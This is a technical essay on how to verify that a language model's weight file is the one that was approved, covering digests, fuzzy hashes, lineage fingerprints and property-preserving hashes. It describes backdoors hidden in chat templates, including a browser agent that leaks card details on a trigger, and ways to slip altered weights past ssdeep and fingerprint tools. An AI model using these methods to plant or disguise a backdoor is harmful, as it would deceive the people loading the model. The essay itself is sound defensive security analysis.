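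Even a check that detects 95 per cent of attacks is not sound, because it misses one in twenty. If 100 blocks were altered, the verifier would have to check about 59 per cent of the model to reduce the chance of missing them all to 1 in 2¹²⁸. The verifier must also choose the sample unpredictably, after the attacker can no longer change the file. If the verifier always checks the first and last megabytes, an attacker can alter the middle without being detected.

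Sampling is much better at detecting widespread damage. Liu and Tsai take their formula from research on checking whether a remote storage company still holds its customers' files. If the company has lost 1 per cent of the blocks, checking about 460 of them gives a 99 per cent chance of noticing, however large the file is. The same method could quickly detect a badly damaged model download, but it would probably miss a single damaged block.

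### Chat templates outside the check

If a verifier checks only the weights, an attacker can put a backdoor outside them. Two papers from 2026 describe backdoors placed entirely in the chat template. The weights stay the same, so their digest matches the recorded one exactly.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* covers 18 models from seven families. With the original template, the models answered 90 per cent of factual questions correctly. With the altered template, accuracy fell to 15 per cent when the user's message contained a trigger phrase, but stayed within about two percentage points of normal on average when it did not. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. The researchers ran three of the models on four programs for serving models, and the attack worked about equally well on all four.

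The consequences were more serious when the model could act for its user. In a staged online purchase, a model controlling a web browser sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server in all four runs that included the trigger, and the purchase went through normally each time. In three runs without the trigger, it sent nothing. On one set of simulated office and banking tasks, the attack succeeded 19 to 69 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

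*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar attack on six open and three closed models. The attack succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time in sentence-classification tasks. A language model asked to look for malicious templates caught only a small fraction of them.

Neither paper reports an alarm from Hugging Face's automatic scans. The scans look for malware and unsafe code, whereas these templates use ordinary formatting commands to give the model extra instructions. Testing the model's answers is also unlikely to reveal an altered template unless the tester happens to use the trigger. Without the trigger, the altered template in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* produces exactly the same text as the original, so the model receives the same input.

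Which checks miss a change to the template depends on where the template is stored. In the GGUF files used for the first attack, the template and the weights share a file, so a digest of the whole file would reveal the change, but hashing only the weights once they are in memory, as Sentry does, would not. Wang and colleagues altered a template stored with the tokenizer, so a verifier who hashed only the weight file would miss the change.

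A verifier can also extract the template and compare it with the original producer's published version. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* recommends this as an easy check but says it is unlikely to work at scale, because companies often customise their templates and would face constant false alarms. A company could avoid these false alarms by recording the digest of its own customised template at approval, since an alarm would then occur only if the template changed afterwards.

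Reviewing templates in advance also looks more manageable than reviewing models. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files, but they contained only 3,130 distinct templates. Reviewers could examine each template once and record its digest. An automatic scanner for suspicious patterns would be quicker, but according to the paper, an attacker could disguise the malicious instructions to evade it.

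### Unsigned regions of signed files

Even a signature that seems to cover a whole file can leave part of it unprotected. Windows programs often carry their signature inside the program file. A signature can't cover the bytes that store it, so the software that verifies it has to skip that part of the file.

*CVE-2013-3900*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes how attackers could add malicious code to the parts of a validly signed program that Windows did not verify. The signature would remain valid, and anyone who ran the program could lose control of their computer.

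Microsoft responded with an update that treated a program as unsigned if it contained data that didn't follow the rules of the signature format. The update caused trouble for some legitimate installers that also stored data there. Microsoft advised developers to use installers that extract content only from the validated portions of the file. It later made the stricter check an option that administrators have to switch on.

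The flaw remained useful to attackers for years. In January 2022, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added it to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, according to CERT.dk's *CVE-2013-3900*. The GCVE vulnerability database shows that CISA still classed exploitation as active in February 2025.

The OpenSSF format avoids this gap by keeping the signature in a separate file, so the verifier can hash every byte of the model's own files. A similar gap can still appear if the verifying program checks every file in the manifest but ignores other files in the folder. If the loading software prefers a different weight format from the signed one, an attacker can leave the signed weights untouched and add their own in the preferred format. Verification then succeeds, but the software loads the attacker's weights. To prevent this, the verifying program can reject folders that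 contain unlisted files, or the loader can open only the files named in the verified manifest.

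## Similarity digests for files and for model weights

Comparing similarity digests might have shown the engineer that her file was close to the approved one, which comparing SHA-256 digests could not do. Breitinger and colleagues define approximate matching as any technique designed to identify similarities between two digital objects, and they expect people to use it mainly for filtering. For example, an investigator with a seized hard disk can't open every file by hand. She could use a resemblance query to find other versions of a document she already has, or a containment query to check whether a large object, such as an image of the whole disk, includes a smaller one.

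Some methods compare raw bytes, and others use a file format's structure. Perceptual hashes match pictures that look alike to people, however the computer stores them. Breitinger and colleagues want designers to state whether the top score means an exact match and whether the algorithm resists attacks. They describe attacks that make similar objects look different or unrelated objects look similar.

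### How ssdeep computes a score

In *Identifying almost identical files using context triggered piecewise hashing*, Kornblum (2006) introduced ssdeep, a program he adapted from a spam filter by Andrew Tridgell. Forensic examiners already used lists of cryptographic digests to identify known files, but changing one bit of a file was enough to prevent a match.

An earlier program, dcfldd, hashed each 512-byte block of a file separately, so overwriting one byte changed only one digest. But inserting a byte at the start shifted the rest of the file by one position and changed every digest. ssdeep avoids this by choosing chunk boundaries based on the file's content.

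The program slides a window along the file, seven bytes wide in the standard version, and computes a number from the bytes inside it. A chunk ends wherever this number leaves a remainder of b − 1 when divided by b, which Kornblum calls the block size. This happens at about one position in every b, so chunks average about b bytes. For a file of N bytes, the program starts with

b = 3 × 2^⌊log₂(N/192)⌋,

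which gives roughly 64 chunks whatever the size of the file. An inserted byte affects only the windows that contain it, and the later boundaries move along with the content.

ssdeep then hashes each chunk with a simple, non-cryptographic function called FNV. It keeps the last six bits of the result and writes them as one of 64 characters. The characters in order form the file's signature. The program also makes a second signature with a block size of 2b, because it can only compare signatures that have the same block size. If the first signature has fewer than 32 characters, the program halves b and starts again.

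To compare two files, ssdeep finds the cost of turning one signature into the other. Inserting or deleting a character costs 1, changing a character costs 3, and swapping two costs 5. If the signatures have l₁ and l₂ characters and the total cost is e, the score is

100 − 100e / (l₁ + l₂).

A score of 100 indicates almost identical files, and 0 indicates no similarity. The released program also returns 0 unless the signatures share a run of seven characters.

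Kornblum warned that two files with the same signature may still differ, because many different chunks produce the same six bits. He advised examiners to run a cryptographic hash first, since it is faster and settles whether the files are identical.

### What ssdeep would report about a weight file

The algorithm lets us estimate how ssdeep would score changes to a model, but these estimates are no substitute for measurements on real weight files. For a 14 GB file with 7 billion 16-bit weights, the formula gives a block size of about 201 million bytes. The file therefore has about 70 chunks, and each signature character covers about 100 million weights.

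If an attacker alters six weights in one of these chunks without moving a boundary, at most one character of the signature changes, and there is a 1 in 64 chance that it stays the same. A changed character adds no more than 3 to the edit distance, so two 64-character signatures would still score above 97.

He can get a perfect score by choosing his changes carefully. FNV repeatedly multiplies its running value by a fixed number and mixes in the next byte. The last six bits of the result depend only on the last six bits of each byte, just as the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the numbers multiplied, so the top two bits of each byte do not affect the characters in the signature.

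In common 16-bit formats, one of those top bits holds the weight's sign. Flipping it turns 0.3 into −0.3 but leaves the signature unchanged, unless the new byte creates or removes a chunk boundary. Each flip affects at most seven windows, and each window has roughly a 1 in 201 million chance of becoming a boundary. An attacker could flip the signs of a million weights and still have about a 97 per cent chance of scoring 100.

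Fine-tuning, by contrast, would drop the score to zero even if it changed only one weight in a million, scattered evenly through the file. Each chunk would contain about 100 altered weights, so nearly every character of the signature would change. An honest four-bit quantisation would also fail to match. It shrinks the file to less than a third of its size, which cuts the block size to a quarter and leaves ssdeep with no pair of signatures it could compare.

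No threshold solves this problem. Even if the verifier requires a score of 100, the file with a million flipped signs can pass, and the honestly quantised file, which scores zero, will fail.

Azarafrooz and Brock (2019), in *Fuzzy Hashing as Perturbation-Consistent Adversarial Kernel Embedding*, cite earlier work for the claim that ssdeep always gives a similarity score of zero once more than 70 bytes of a file have changed. This is plausible for changes spread across the file, but it can't be true of 70 neighbouring bytes in one chunk, because changing those would normally affect only one or two characters of the digest. They report that another digest, sdhash, still recognises a file after random changes to as much as 1.1 per cent of it. Fine-tuning can easily change a larger share of a model's bytes than that. An sdhash digest is also 2 to 3 per cent as long as its input, or 280 to 420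 MB for this model.

### TLSH

TLSH, named after the security company Trend Micro, is a digest intended for detecting malware and grouping related samples. Uhlig, Struppek and colleagues describe the algorithm in *Combining AI and AM* (2023). It slides a five-byte window along the file, hashes the bytes in the window, and uses the results to increase the counts in an array of buckets. It then ranks the buckets by count and records which quarter of the ranking each one falls into. These records and a short header form a 72-character digest. A distance of 0 between two digests means they are very similar, while a distance near 1,000 means they are not similar.

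The buckets record how often each pattern of bytes occurs but not where it occurs. Reversing the order of the layers in a weight file would ruin the model but change only the windows where two layers meet, so the digest would hardly change. Altering six 16-bit weights would affect at most 36 of the file's 14 billion windows.

TLSH may tolerate fine-tuning better than ssdeep, because small adjustments to many weights can leave the overall mix of byte patterns much the same. But it would tolerate a harmful fine-tune in the same way. Two unrelated models might also have similar byte patterns if their weights follow similar distributions, and only tests on real models could show how often that happens.

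Both digests are poor at finding a small fragment of a known file inside a larger one. When Uhlig and colleagues hid fragments in JavaScript files, ssdeep and TLSH classified the files with 50 per cent accuracy, no better than chance. A neural network they trained to classify the files from their digests reached 93 per cent. A known malicious chat template would be a very small fragment of a GGUF file, so neither digest is likely to reveal it.

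### Hashes designed for weights

Models are hard to compare by their bytes because saving the same weights in a different format changes most of the bytes. Researchers have therefore adapted perceptual hashing to the weights, mainly to help owners find pirated copies of their models.

*Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping* (Yang and Chen, 2025) describes several earlier methods of hashing models. One, normal-test-statistic hashing, measures how far a network's weights depart from a bell curve and converts the results into a string of bits. It assumes that the trained weights roughly follow a bell curve, which depends on how the developer set the starting weights and whether training penalised large ones. Later methods trained neural networks to produce the hashes. The first of these could also locate altered regions of a model, but it often misidentified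 unrelated models as copies. Another reduced such errors to 3 per cent while detecting over 98 per cent of pirated models.

Yang and Chen wanted a method that didn't require a trained network or weights with a bell-shaped distribution. Their piracy hash keeps the largest sixteenth of the weights by absolute value and divides them into segments. For each segment, it computes the skewness, which measures how lopsided the values are, and the kurtosis, which measures how sharply peaked their distribution is. It adds a description of the network's layers and converts everything into 484 bits. Two models count as related if a weighted share of differing bits is below 0.32.

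The method was tested on eight small image-recognition networks. All pairs of different networks were at least 0.3485 apart, so all were correctly judged unrelated, though the closest pair was not far above the threshold. Six of the networks had learned to recognise objects such as animals and vehicles, and all six still matched their originals after further training on photographs of house numbers. Pruning sets small weights to zero, and copies pruned at rates below 70 per cent also matched.

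Normal-test-statistic hashing failed to detect the fine-tuned copies. The method assumes that a network's weights follow a bell curve, and Yang and Chen deliberately trained their test networks to violate that assumption, so the comparison doesn't show how the method performs when the assumption holds.

The piracy hash also matched networks made by distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate another's outputs. In these tests, both networks had the same architecture. Distillation normally copies no weights, so the hash may partly reflect the architecture and the style of training. Yang and Chen report distances between unrelated models only where the architectures differ. A harder test would compare two independently trained networks with the same architecture.

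For someone deciding whether to load a model, a match after the model has been retrained for a different task is a false acceptance. An attacker could also alter the fifteen sixteenths of the weights that the statistics leave out, as long as he keeps each one below the size at which the hash would include it.

Yang and Chen XOR the hash with a secret key so that outsiders can't predict the result. XOR flips the bits of the hash wherever the key has a 1. But comparing two hashes that use the same key cancels the flips, so an attacker who has the original model can compute both unkeyed hashes and learn the exact distance between them without the key.

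### Locating altered weights

Yang and Chen use a separate hash to find tampering. For most of the networks, it splits the weights into 450 blocks and computes the mean of each block. It then runs each mean through 100 rounds of a chaotic formula, which turns a tiny difference at the start into a large one, and records the sign and four digits of the result. A changed block should produce visibly different digits.

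In tests that added random noise to between 10 and 50 per cent of each network, the hash located more than 99 per cent of the altered blocks at every level. Without the chaotic step, it found only about half of the altered blocks in one network and about a third in another.

Random noise is an easy test because it nearly always changes the mean. An attacker can instead swap two weights in the same block, which changes the model but not the mean, so the chaotic formula has no difference to amplify. Rounding might still change the last digit of the computed mean, but the attacker can try other pairs until the rounded mean is the same. The formula could also turn a harmless rounding difference between the signer's processor and the verifier's into a false alarm.

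Ordinary SHA-256 digests of the 450 blocks would take up 14,400 bytes and locate every altered block exactly, including one with two swapped weights.

A single identifier can't easily serve both to find copies of a model and to confirm that a model is unchanged. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 190 papers and other contributions, observes that checking copyright calls for an identifier that survives changes to the model, while checking integrity often relies on a fragile one. An owner looking for stolen copies wants fine-tuned versions to match, but a verifier about to load an approved model needs to detect any fine-tuning.

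### Fingerprints of a language model's lineage

Research on language models has moved towards tracing which model another came from. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a study which found that more than 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. It also describes a July 2025 dispute in which an anonymous group claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group had compared the spread of the weights in each layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models, against roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied the claim.

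Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool to investigate such claims. For a model with 7 billion weights, it downloads between 100 and 300 MB instead of about 15 GB. It takes 32 blocks of 16,384 values from each large table of weights and reads many of the smaller parts in full. One of its measures is cosine similarity. For weights w₁, …, wₙ in one model and w′₁, …, w′ₙ in the other, this is

Σ wᵢw′ᵢ / (√Σ wᵢ² × √Σ w′ᵢ²).

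The result is 1 if the two sets of weights are identical or differ only in overall scale, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The tool combines this result with three other kinds of evidence to estimate the probability that one model derives from the other.

In a test on real models, the tool identified the correct parent for all 13 derived models in the scored set. The lowest probability it assigned to a true parent was 0.94, and the highest it assigned to any of 107 unrelated pairs was 0.66. The sample is small, and Bin Adil and Aamir interpret the result as showing no errors at this scale. The tool can also estimate the proportions used in a merged model, which is made by averaging the weights of several others. For one merge of three models, its estimates were within 0.011 of the published values.

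The same measurements show why a lineage match can't be used to authorise loading a model. The first three rows below are from Bin Adil and Aamir's tests. The last is calculated for a model with 7 billion weights, assuming an attacker changes six of them by 100 times the typical size of a weight.

| Models compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| A four-bit copy of Mistral 7B and an unrelated model of the same shape | 0.003 |
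| A four-bit copy of Mistral 7B and the original | 0.998 |
| A lightly fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and the original | 0.9998 |
| A model with six altered weights and the original | 0.999996 |

Any threshold low enough to accept the legitimate four-bit copy would also accept the fine-tuned model and the one with six altered weights. The tool labelled the fine-tuned model a quantised copy, which Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge was an error. They say that quantisation to four bits or fewer and light fine-tuning produce cosine similarities in the same range.

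The attacker could also change only weights that the tool doesn't sample. The tool's code is public, and it always reads the same positions in tables of a given size, so anyone can work out which weights it skips. In a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, it skips about 97 per cent. A model changed only in the skipped positions could presumably still receive the tool's EXACT_COPY verdict, which depends on the sampled weights and on hashes of the model's structure and tokenizer.

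All of this is acceptable in a tool for settling disputes about origin. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake the tool could make, and they word its findings as "statistically consistent with derivation", which is also true of a backdoored copy.

Other researchers have tried to make lineage tests better at telling related models from unrelated ones. In *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), Thakur and Khoury found that training gives many networks a similar pattern in their weights even when they have no common ancestor. Their test removes this pattern before comparing two models. On small networks and versions of GPT-2, it completely separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantised descendants from independent and distilled models. It also correctly classified ten public Llama 2 models, three related and seven unrelated. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) argues that existing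 approaches fail in many lineage comparisons, and proposes a fingerprint based on the geometry of the weights.

Some fingerprints depend on how a model processes text. *TokenPrint* (2026) computes one from 250 runs of each model and can compare models that share no weights, though it presents the results as leads for further analysis. *FNF* (2026) compares patterns of activity inside the networks. It could still match a model to its original after fine-tuning on 700 billion tokens (word fragments). Such a match is strong evidence of ancestry, but that much training could have changed the model's behaviour a great deal.

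### Blocklists and allowlists

How useful a similarity digest is depends on whether it is used for a blocklist, which names files to refuse, or an allowlist, which names files that may run. To get past a blocklist, an attacker has to make a malicious file look different from every file on the list while keeping it working. Approximate matching makes this harder because changing a single bit is no longer enough.

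An attacker trying to get past an allowlist can start with a copy of an approved file. If he needs only six changes to plant a backdoor, the modified file is close enough to the original to pass most similarity checks. Loosening the threshold to admit more legitimate variants also lets him make more changes.

Even on a blocklist, ssdeep offers limited protection against someone who knows how it works. Baier and Breitinger, in *Security Aspects of Piecewise Hashing in Computer Forensics*, conclude that it does not withstand an active adversary, and describe ways to disguise a known bad file without changing what it means to the user. This could take little effort, because a match requires a shared run of seven characters, and nine well-placed changes to a 64-character signature are enough to break every such run.

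*Security Aspects of Fuzzy Hashing* (Breitinger and Baier, 2011) gives the example of a JPEG image whose ssdeep signature has a block size of 1,536, while the signature of an altered copy has a block size of 6,144. These block sizes are too far apart for ssdeep to compare the two signatures, so it can't report any similarity.

Breitinger and Baier also describe attacks on allowlists, in which a file with completely different content gets a high score against an approved one. The attacker can add byte sequences that create chunk boundaries, or edit one byte in each chunk. They say this takes more computation than evading a blocklist, but still very little. Each chunk contributes one of 64 characters, so an attacker expects to find the right character after about 64 tries. Once the boundaries are in place, matching a whole 64-character signature would take about 4,100 tries.

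Designers of weight hashes and lineage fingerprints mostly worry about a pirate who wants his copy to look unrelated to the original. He can reorder or rotate the weights so that the model gives the same answers but direct comparisons of the weights fail. Bin Adil and Aamir include a measure based on quantities that survive such changes, but they note that published attacks have defeated fingerprints previously thought robust. Someone trying to pass off an altered model as the approved one doesn't need these evasion techniques, because the altered model's fingerprint already matches.

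Mistakes also do less harm in some uses. In *SIREN*, Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues (2025) used ssdeep to identify the software people were running on the LUMI supercomputer, since users often give their programs uninformative names such as "a.out". With data from 12 volunteers and 13,448 jobs, they could recognise different versions of the same application. Confusing two programs there makes the operators' statistics slightly wrong, whereas a model server that makes the same mistake may run a backdoored model.

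A system can use approximate matching to look for bad files and exact matching to approve good ones. *Half-Moon Cookie* (Zhang, Chakraborti and Reiter, 2026) proposes this for files that people send each other, such as email attachments. The sender's computer calculates a similarity digest of the file, and a server refuses the file if the digest is within a set distance of any entry on its blocklist. The computer and the server make this comparison under encryption, so neither learns the other's data.

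If the file passes, the server adds a token to an allowlist. The token is cryptographically bound to that file, so a slightly altered version won't match it. Before opening the file, the recipient checks that the token is still on the list, which lets the server withdraw approval if the file is later found to be dangerous. A model registry could work the same way, comparing new uploads with known malicious models by similarity and recording an exact digest for each model it approves.

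## Digests that prove two inputs lie within a set distance

An attacker who knows how ssdeep or TLSH works can look for changes to a file that barely affect its score. Cryptographers have designed digests that resist this attack. A verifier can compare two of them to learn whether the original inputs differ in fewer than a set number of places, and an attacker can't feasibly find inputs that make the comparison give the wrong answer.

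These digests are a type of property-preserving hash. The hash function compresses each input separately, and a second procedure uses the two digests to check whether the inputs have some property, such as being close together. Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions*, defined what it means for such a hash to resist an attacker.

### What the digest has to guarantee

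A property-preserving hash has three parts. Sample picks a hash function h at random from a large family, Hash computes the digest h(x) of an input x, and Eval takes two digests and returns yes or no. P(x, y) is the true answer to whether the inputs x and y have the property.

The basic guarantee is that for any two inputs chosen before h, Eval almost never gives the wrong answer. But an attacker can read h before choosing the inputs. Boyle and colleagues give the example of a digest made by multiplying the input's bits by a random matrix. An attacker who has the matrix can solve simultaneous equations to find two inputs that have the same digest but are probably far apart.

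The strongest guarantee that Boyle and colleagues define is direct-access robustness. For every adversary A with realistic computing power,

Pr[h ← Sample; (x, y) ← A(h) : Eval(h, h(x), h(y)) ≠ P(x, y)] is negligible.

The adversary must have only a negligible chance of success, even though it receives the full description of h and chooses both inputs. "Negligible" means the probability shrinks extremely fast as the designer raises a security parameter λ, often set to 128. The definition covers both false acceptance and false rejection.

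Exact matching is a special case. Holmgren, Liu and colleagues point out in *Nearly Optimal Property Preserving Hashing* that a collision-resistant hash function meets this definition when the property is that x and y are equal.

Boyle and colleagues also define weaker forms of robustness, in which the adversary can submit inputs but can't see the hash function's code. These forms might be enough for a company that computes all its digests on one guarded server, but they would not suit a public model hub, where everyone who downloads a model must be able to compute its digest.

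Their own constructions distinguish inputs within a lower distance limit from inputs beyond an upper one, and may give either answer in between. One of them picks many overlapping groups of positions in the input and applies an ordinary collision-resistant hash to each group. If two inputs are close, most of the group hashes match, and if they are far apart, many differ. A verifier could use such a test by choosing an upper limit she would accept, although she might then reject some honest files below it.

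*Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions for Hamming Distance and More*, by Fleischhacker and Simkin, removes the gap, but the security of its method depends on a new assumption that few people have studied. The method is also slow because it needs several exponentiations for every bit of input.

### Counting differences with a table

In *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions*, Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin (2021) replaced the new assumption with a well-studied one and the exponentiations with additions. Their method accepts two bit strings of the same length if their Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they differ, is below a threshold t.

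The first step turns each string into a set of numbers. For position i, the set contains 2i − 1 if the bit is 1 and 2i if the bit is 0. The string 101 becomes {1, 4, 5}, and 111 becomes {1, 3, 5}. These strings differ in one position, so two numbers, 3 and 4, each appear in only one of the sets. Every differing position adds two such numbers, so if two strings differ in fewer than t positions, fewer than 2t numbers appear in only one set.

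The second step condenses the set into a table, which is the digest. Every possible number x has its own code A(x), a fixed list of random values. For each x in the set, the program adds A(x) to one cell in each row of the table, using a random function to choose the column.

To compare two digests, the verifier subtracts one table from the other, cell by cell. Numbers that belong to both sets cancel, so only the differences remain. She then looks for a cell that holds a single code, identifies the number it belongs to, and removes that code from every row. This often leaves another code alone in its cell, and she repeats the step. She accepts if the table empties and she has removed fewer than 2t numbers. If codes remain but none is alone in its cell, she concludes that the inputs are too far apart.

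This peeling process comes from an older data structure that gives no guarantee when an adversary chooses the inputs. An adversary might look for two close inputs on which the peeling gets stuck. Fleischhacker and colleagues prove that, with overwhelming probability over the random choice of columns, no such pair exists, so even an adversary with unlimited computing power could not find one.

He might also try to make several codes in one cell add up to the code of a different number. Suppose the codes are pairs of values, added modulo 7, and three numbers have the codes (3, 5), (1, 6) and (4, 4). The first two codes add up to (4, 11), which is (4, 4) modulo 7. A cell holding the first two numbers would therefore look as if it held only the third, and the count would be wrong.

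Sums like this also exist in the full-sized scheme, but finding one would solve the short integer solution problem. This is the problem of finding a list s of small whole numbers, not all zero, such that As = 0 modulo q, where A is a random matrix whose columns are the codes. In the example, s is (1, 1, −1). The same argument rules out a table that empties before the verifier has counted every difference.

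Solving random cases of this problem is at least as hard as solving the worst cases of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. All known algorithms for those lattice problems take exponentially longer as the number of dimensions grows. The hardness of these problems is an assumption, like the collision resistance of SHA-256, but researchers have tested it for decades.

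When the distance between the inputs exceeds the threshold, the verifier learns only that they are too far apart. *Privacy-Preserving Hamming Distance Computation with Property-Preserving Hashing* (Zhao, 2025) builds on the same framework to estimate the distance itself, starting with a method based on binary search.

### How long the digest must be

The table has about λ rows and a number of columns proportional to t, and each cell holds about λ values. The digest therefore takes about λ²t bits, ignoring logarithmic factors. Fleischhacker and colleagues also prove that any digest that tests this distance needs roughly t bits.

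Holmgren and colleagues prove a more precise limit, and their argument shows why these digests can't be short. Suppose someone has the digest of an unknown n-bit string x, and a string y that differs from x in exactly t places. They flip one bit of y, hash the result, and compare the two digests with a test that accepts distances up to t. If the flipped bit was one of the differences, the distance falls to t − 1 and the test accepts. Otherwise, the distance rises to t + 1 and the test rejects. By repeating this for each bit of y, they can work out all of x.

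He could also guess the m-bit digest and y at random. The chance of getting both right is C(n, t) / (2ᵐ × 2ⁿ), where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t positions out of n. Nobody can guess n random bits with a probability above 1/2ⁿ, so the digest must have at least about log₂ C(n, t) bits, even if it only has to work for inputs chosen without knowledge of h.

Holmgren and colleagues come close to this limit with error-correcting codes, which storage and communication systems use to repair damaged data. Their digest contains a short summary of x called a syndrome. Subtracting the syndromes of x and y gives the syndrome of x − y. A decoder can use this to list the possible patterns of up to t differences.

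The digest also contains a collision-resistant hash that allows subtraction in the same way, like the lattice hashing in Sentry. The verifier uses it to check whether any pattern on the list is the true difference. If the inputs are too far apart, every pattern on the list is wrong, and a wrong pattern could pass the check only through a hash collision. The digest's size grows as t log n, plus the length of one ordinary hash.

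### The cost for a small language model

Take a model with 1.1 billion weights of four bits each, and ignore the scales stored with them. It has 4.4 × 10⁹ bits, or 550 MB. Suppose the verifier is willing to accept up to two million changed bits, about one in 2,200. Published formulas give these sizes, with λ = 128 where it applies:

| What the verifier stores | Formula | Size |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 digest, for exact matching | 256 bits | 32 bytes |
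| Least possible for a distance digest | log₂ C(n, t) | 3.1 MB |
| Approximate size of later schemes | t log₂ n | 8 MB |
| Holmgren and colleagues, without robustness | 2t log₂ n + λ | 16 MB |
| The whole model | n | 550 MB |
| Fleischhacker and colleagues | tλ² log₂(2n + 3) | 135 GB |

The lattice table would be about 250 times the size of the model. Under its formula, the table saves space only if the verifier allows fewer than about 8,100 changed bits. The robust version of Holmgren and colleagues' scheme takes at most 58 per cent more space, plus one hash, so a robust digest of 16 to 26 MB looks achievable.

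That is about half a million times as long as a SHA-256 digest, but small compared with the model. The approver could store it as a separate file and list its SHA-256 digest in the signed manifest. A verifier who has an archived copy of the approved model doesn't need it, because she can count the differences directly, as the engineer did.

Digests may be much shorter if the verifier only has to distinguish distances below t from distances above, say, 1.1t, and may give either answer in between. Without robustness, such a test needs a digest whose length depends only on λ, not on the size of the file or the threshold. Holmgren and colleagues leave open whether a digest this short can be robust.

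### Repairing the file instead of accepting it

A verifier who is about to load a model has the candidate file as well as its digest. When she peels the table, she learns which positions differ from the approved file. She can flip those bits in her copy and compare the SHA-256 digest of the result with the recorded one. If they match, the corrected copy is the approved model, and she can load it.

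This would solve the engineer's problem if her file has the same layout as the approved one and the differences are within the threshold. She wouldn't need to decide whether the differences are harmless, because she would have removed them. She would also download less, perhaps 16 MB instead of 550 MB.

Secure sketches predate robust property-preserving hashes. A secure sketch is a short summary of a file that lets anyone with a similar file recover the original. Boyle and colleagues warn that a sketch alone does not protect against an adversary who constructs a distant file that the system wrongly accepts as close. Holmgren and colleagues prevent this by storing a collision-resistant hash of the original with the sketch and checking the recovered file against it.

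Repair doesn't help someone who wants to keep the changes, such as someone who has fine-tuned the model. Hamming distance also can't compare a 16-bit original with its four-bit copy, because the two have different lengths. Inserting even one byte near the start of a file shifts everything after it, which can make about half of the later bits differ.

### Measuring the size of each change

Hamming distance also ignores how much a changed bit matters. In ordinary binary, a four-bit weight that goes from 7 to 8 changes from 0111 to 1000, which counts as four differences. A weight that goes from 0 to 8 changes from 0000 to 1000, which counts as only one. A better measure for weights would be the ℓ₁ distance, which adds up the sizes of the changes:

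|x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + … + |xₙ − yₙ|.

*Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar, 2025) proposes what it describes as the first property-preserving hash for an ℓ1 distance. The hash was designed for images, whose pixels have values from 0 to 255. The test adds up the increases from the reference to the candidate, adds up the decreases separately, and sets a limit on each total. If the reference is (7, 3, 12) and the candidate is (8, 3, 10), the increases add up to 1 and the decreases to 2.

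The scheme assigns a different public number aᵢ to each position and turns the image into a polynomial,

σₓ(z) = (1 − a₁z)^x₁ × (1 − a₂z)^x₂ × … × (1 − aₙz)^xₙ,

with all arithmetic modulo a prime p slightly larger than n. The digest consists of the first t + 1 coefficients, where t is the sum of the two limits, so it has about t log₂ n bits.

Dividing one image's polynomial by the other's cancels the factors they share and leaves a fraction whose numerator and denominator have degrees equal to the total increase and the total decrease. The verifier has only the first coefficients of this fraction, but if both totals are within their limits, Euclid's algorithm for finding common divisors can recover the degrees. Similarly, someone who sees 0.142857 and knows that the denominator is small can work out that the fraction is 1/7.

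Asghar and colleagues implemented the scheme in Python and set t to 1 per cent of the largest possible distance. For a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, computing the digest took 0.26 seconds and comparing two digests took 0.08 seconds. They split colour images of 224 × 224 pixels into 1,000 blocks, each with its own threshold. Comparing one block took 0.013 seconds, so the whole image took 13 seconds. Allowing a 14 per cent change raised the comparison time per block to 0.26 seconds.

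A model with 1.1 billion eight-bit weights has about 7,300 times as many values as the larger image. At the same pace and the same 1 per cent tolerance, comparing its blocks one after another would take about 26 hours. Splitting the work across many processors and using faster code would reduce that time.

The size of the digest is a harder problem to solve. For the small greyscale image, a threshold of 78 gives a 749-bit digest, 12 per cent of the image's size. The timing test used a threshold of 2,007. For that threshold, the formula gives about 19,300 bits, three times the size of the image, so it would be simpler to store the image.

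### Which error the ℓ₁ scheme rules out

Asghar and colleagues wanted to stop people from evading a filter by slightly altering a banned image. They prove that their scheme never misses a pair of images within its limits, even if an attacker knows every detail of the hash function.

That guarantee suits a blocklist, but authorising a model requires the opposite one, that an attacker can't make a distant model look close. Asghar and colleagues estimate that, for the larger images, a distant pair chosen independently of the hash function has a less than 1 in 2⁵¹ chance of looking close. They support the estimate with simulations but don't prove it. They also say that an attacker who knows the hash function may be able to find such a pair. They give some evidence that the search would take a lot of computation, mainly by showing that one brute-force method would.

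The Hamming-distance schemes of Fleischhacker and colleagues and of Holmgren and colleagues rule out both errors, under their assumptions. Boyle and colleagues give face recognition as a reason for this kind of digest, and Asghar and colleagues test theirs on photographs, but neither paper tries it on model weights.

These proofs don't show that every model within the threshold deserves approval. If the verifier in the worked example applied the same threshold to a whole GGUF file, an attacker could replace a 2.5 kB chat template with a malicious one of the same length. That would change at most about 20,000 bits, or 1 per cent of the number she allows, so the digests would correctly show that the two files are close.

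## How much a small change to the weights can alter a model

The engineer can't tell from the distance alone whether her file is safe to load, even if nobody can forge the measurement. Safety depends on the worst change that fits within that distance, which in a neural network can be far more harmful than a typical one.

### The attacker chooses from everything the check accepts

A threshold check accepts every set of weights w′ within a distance ε of the approved weights w. Honest processing produces only a few of these, such as the weights from a rebuild on a different processor, but an attacker can submit any of them. The check is therefore sound only if every set of weights within ε is acceptable.

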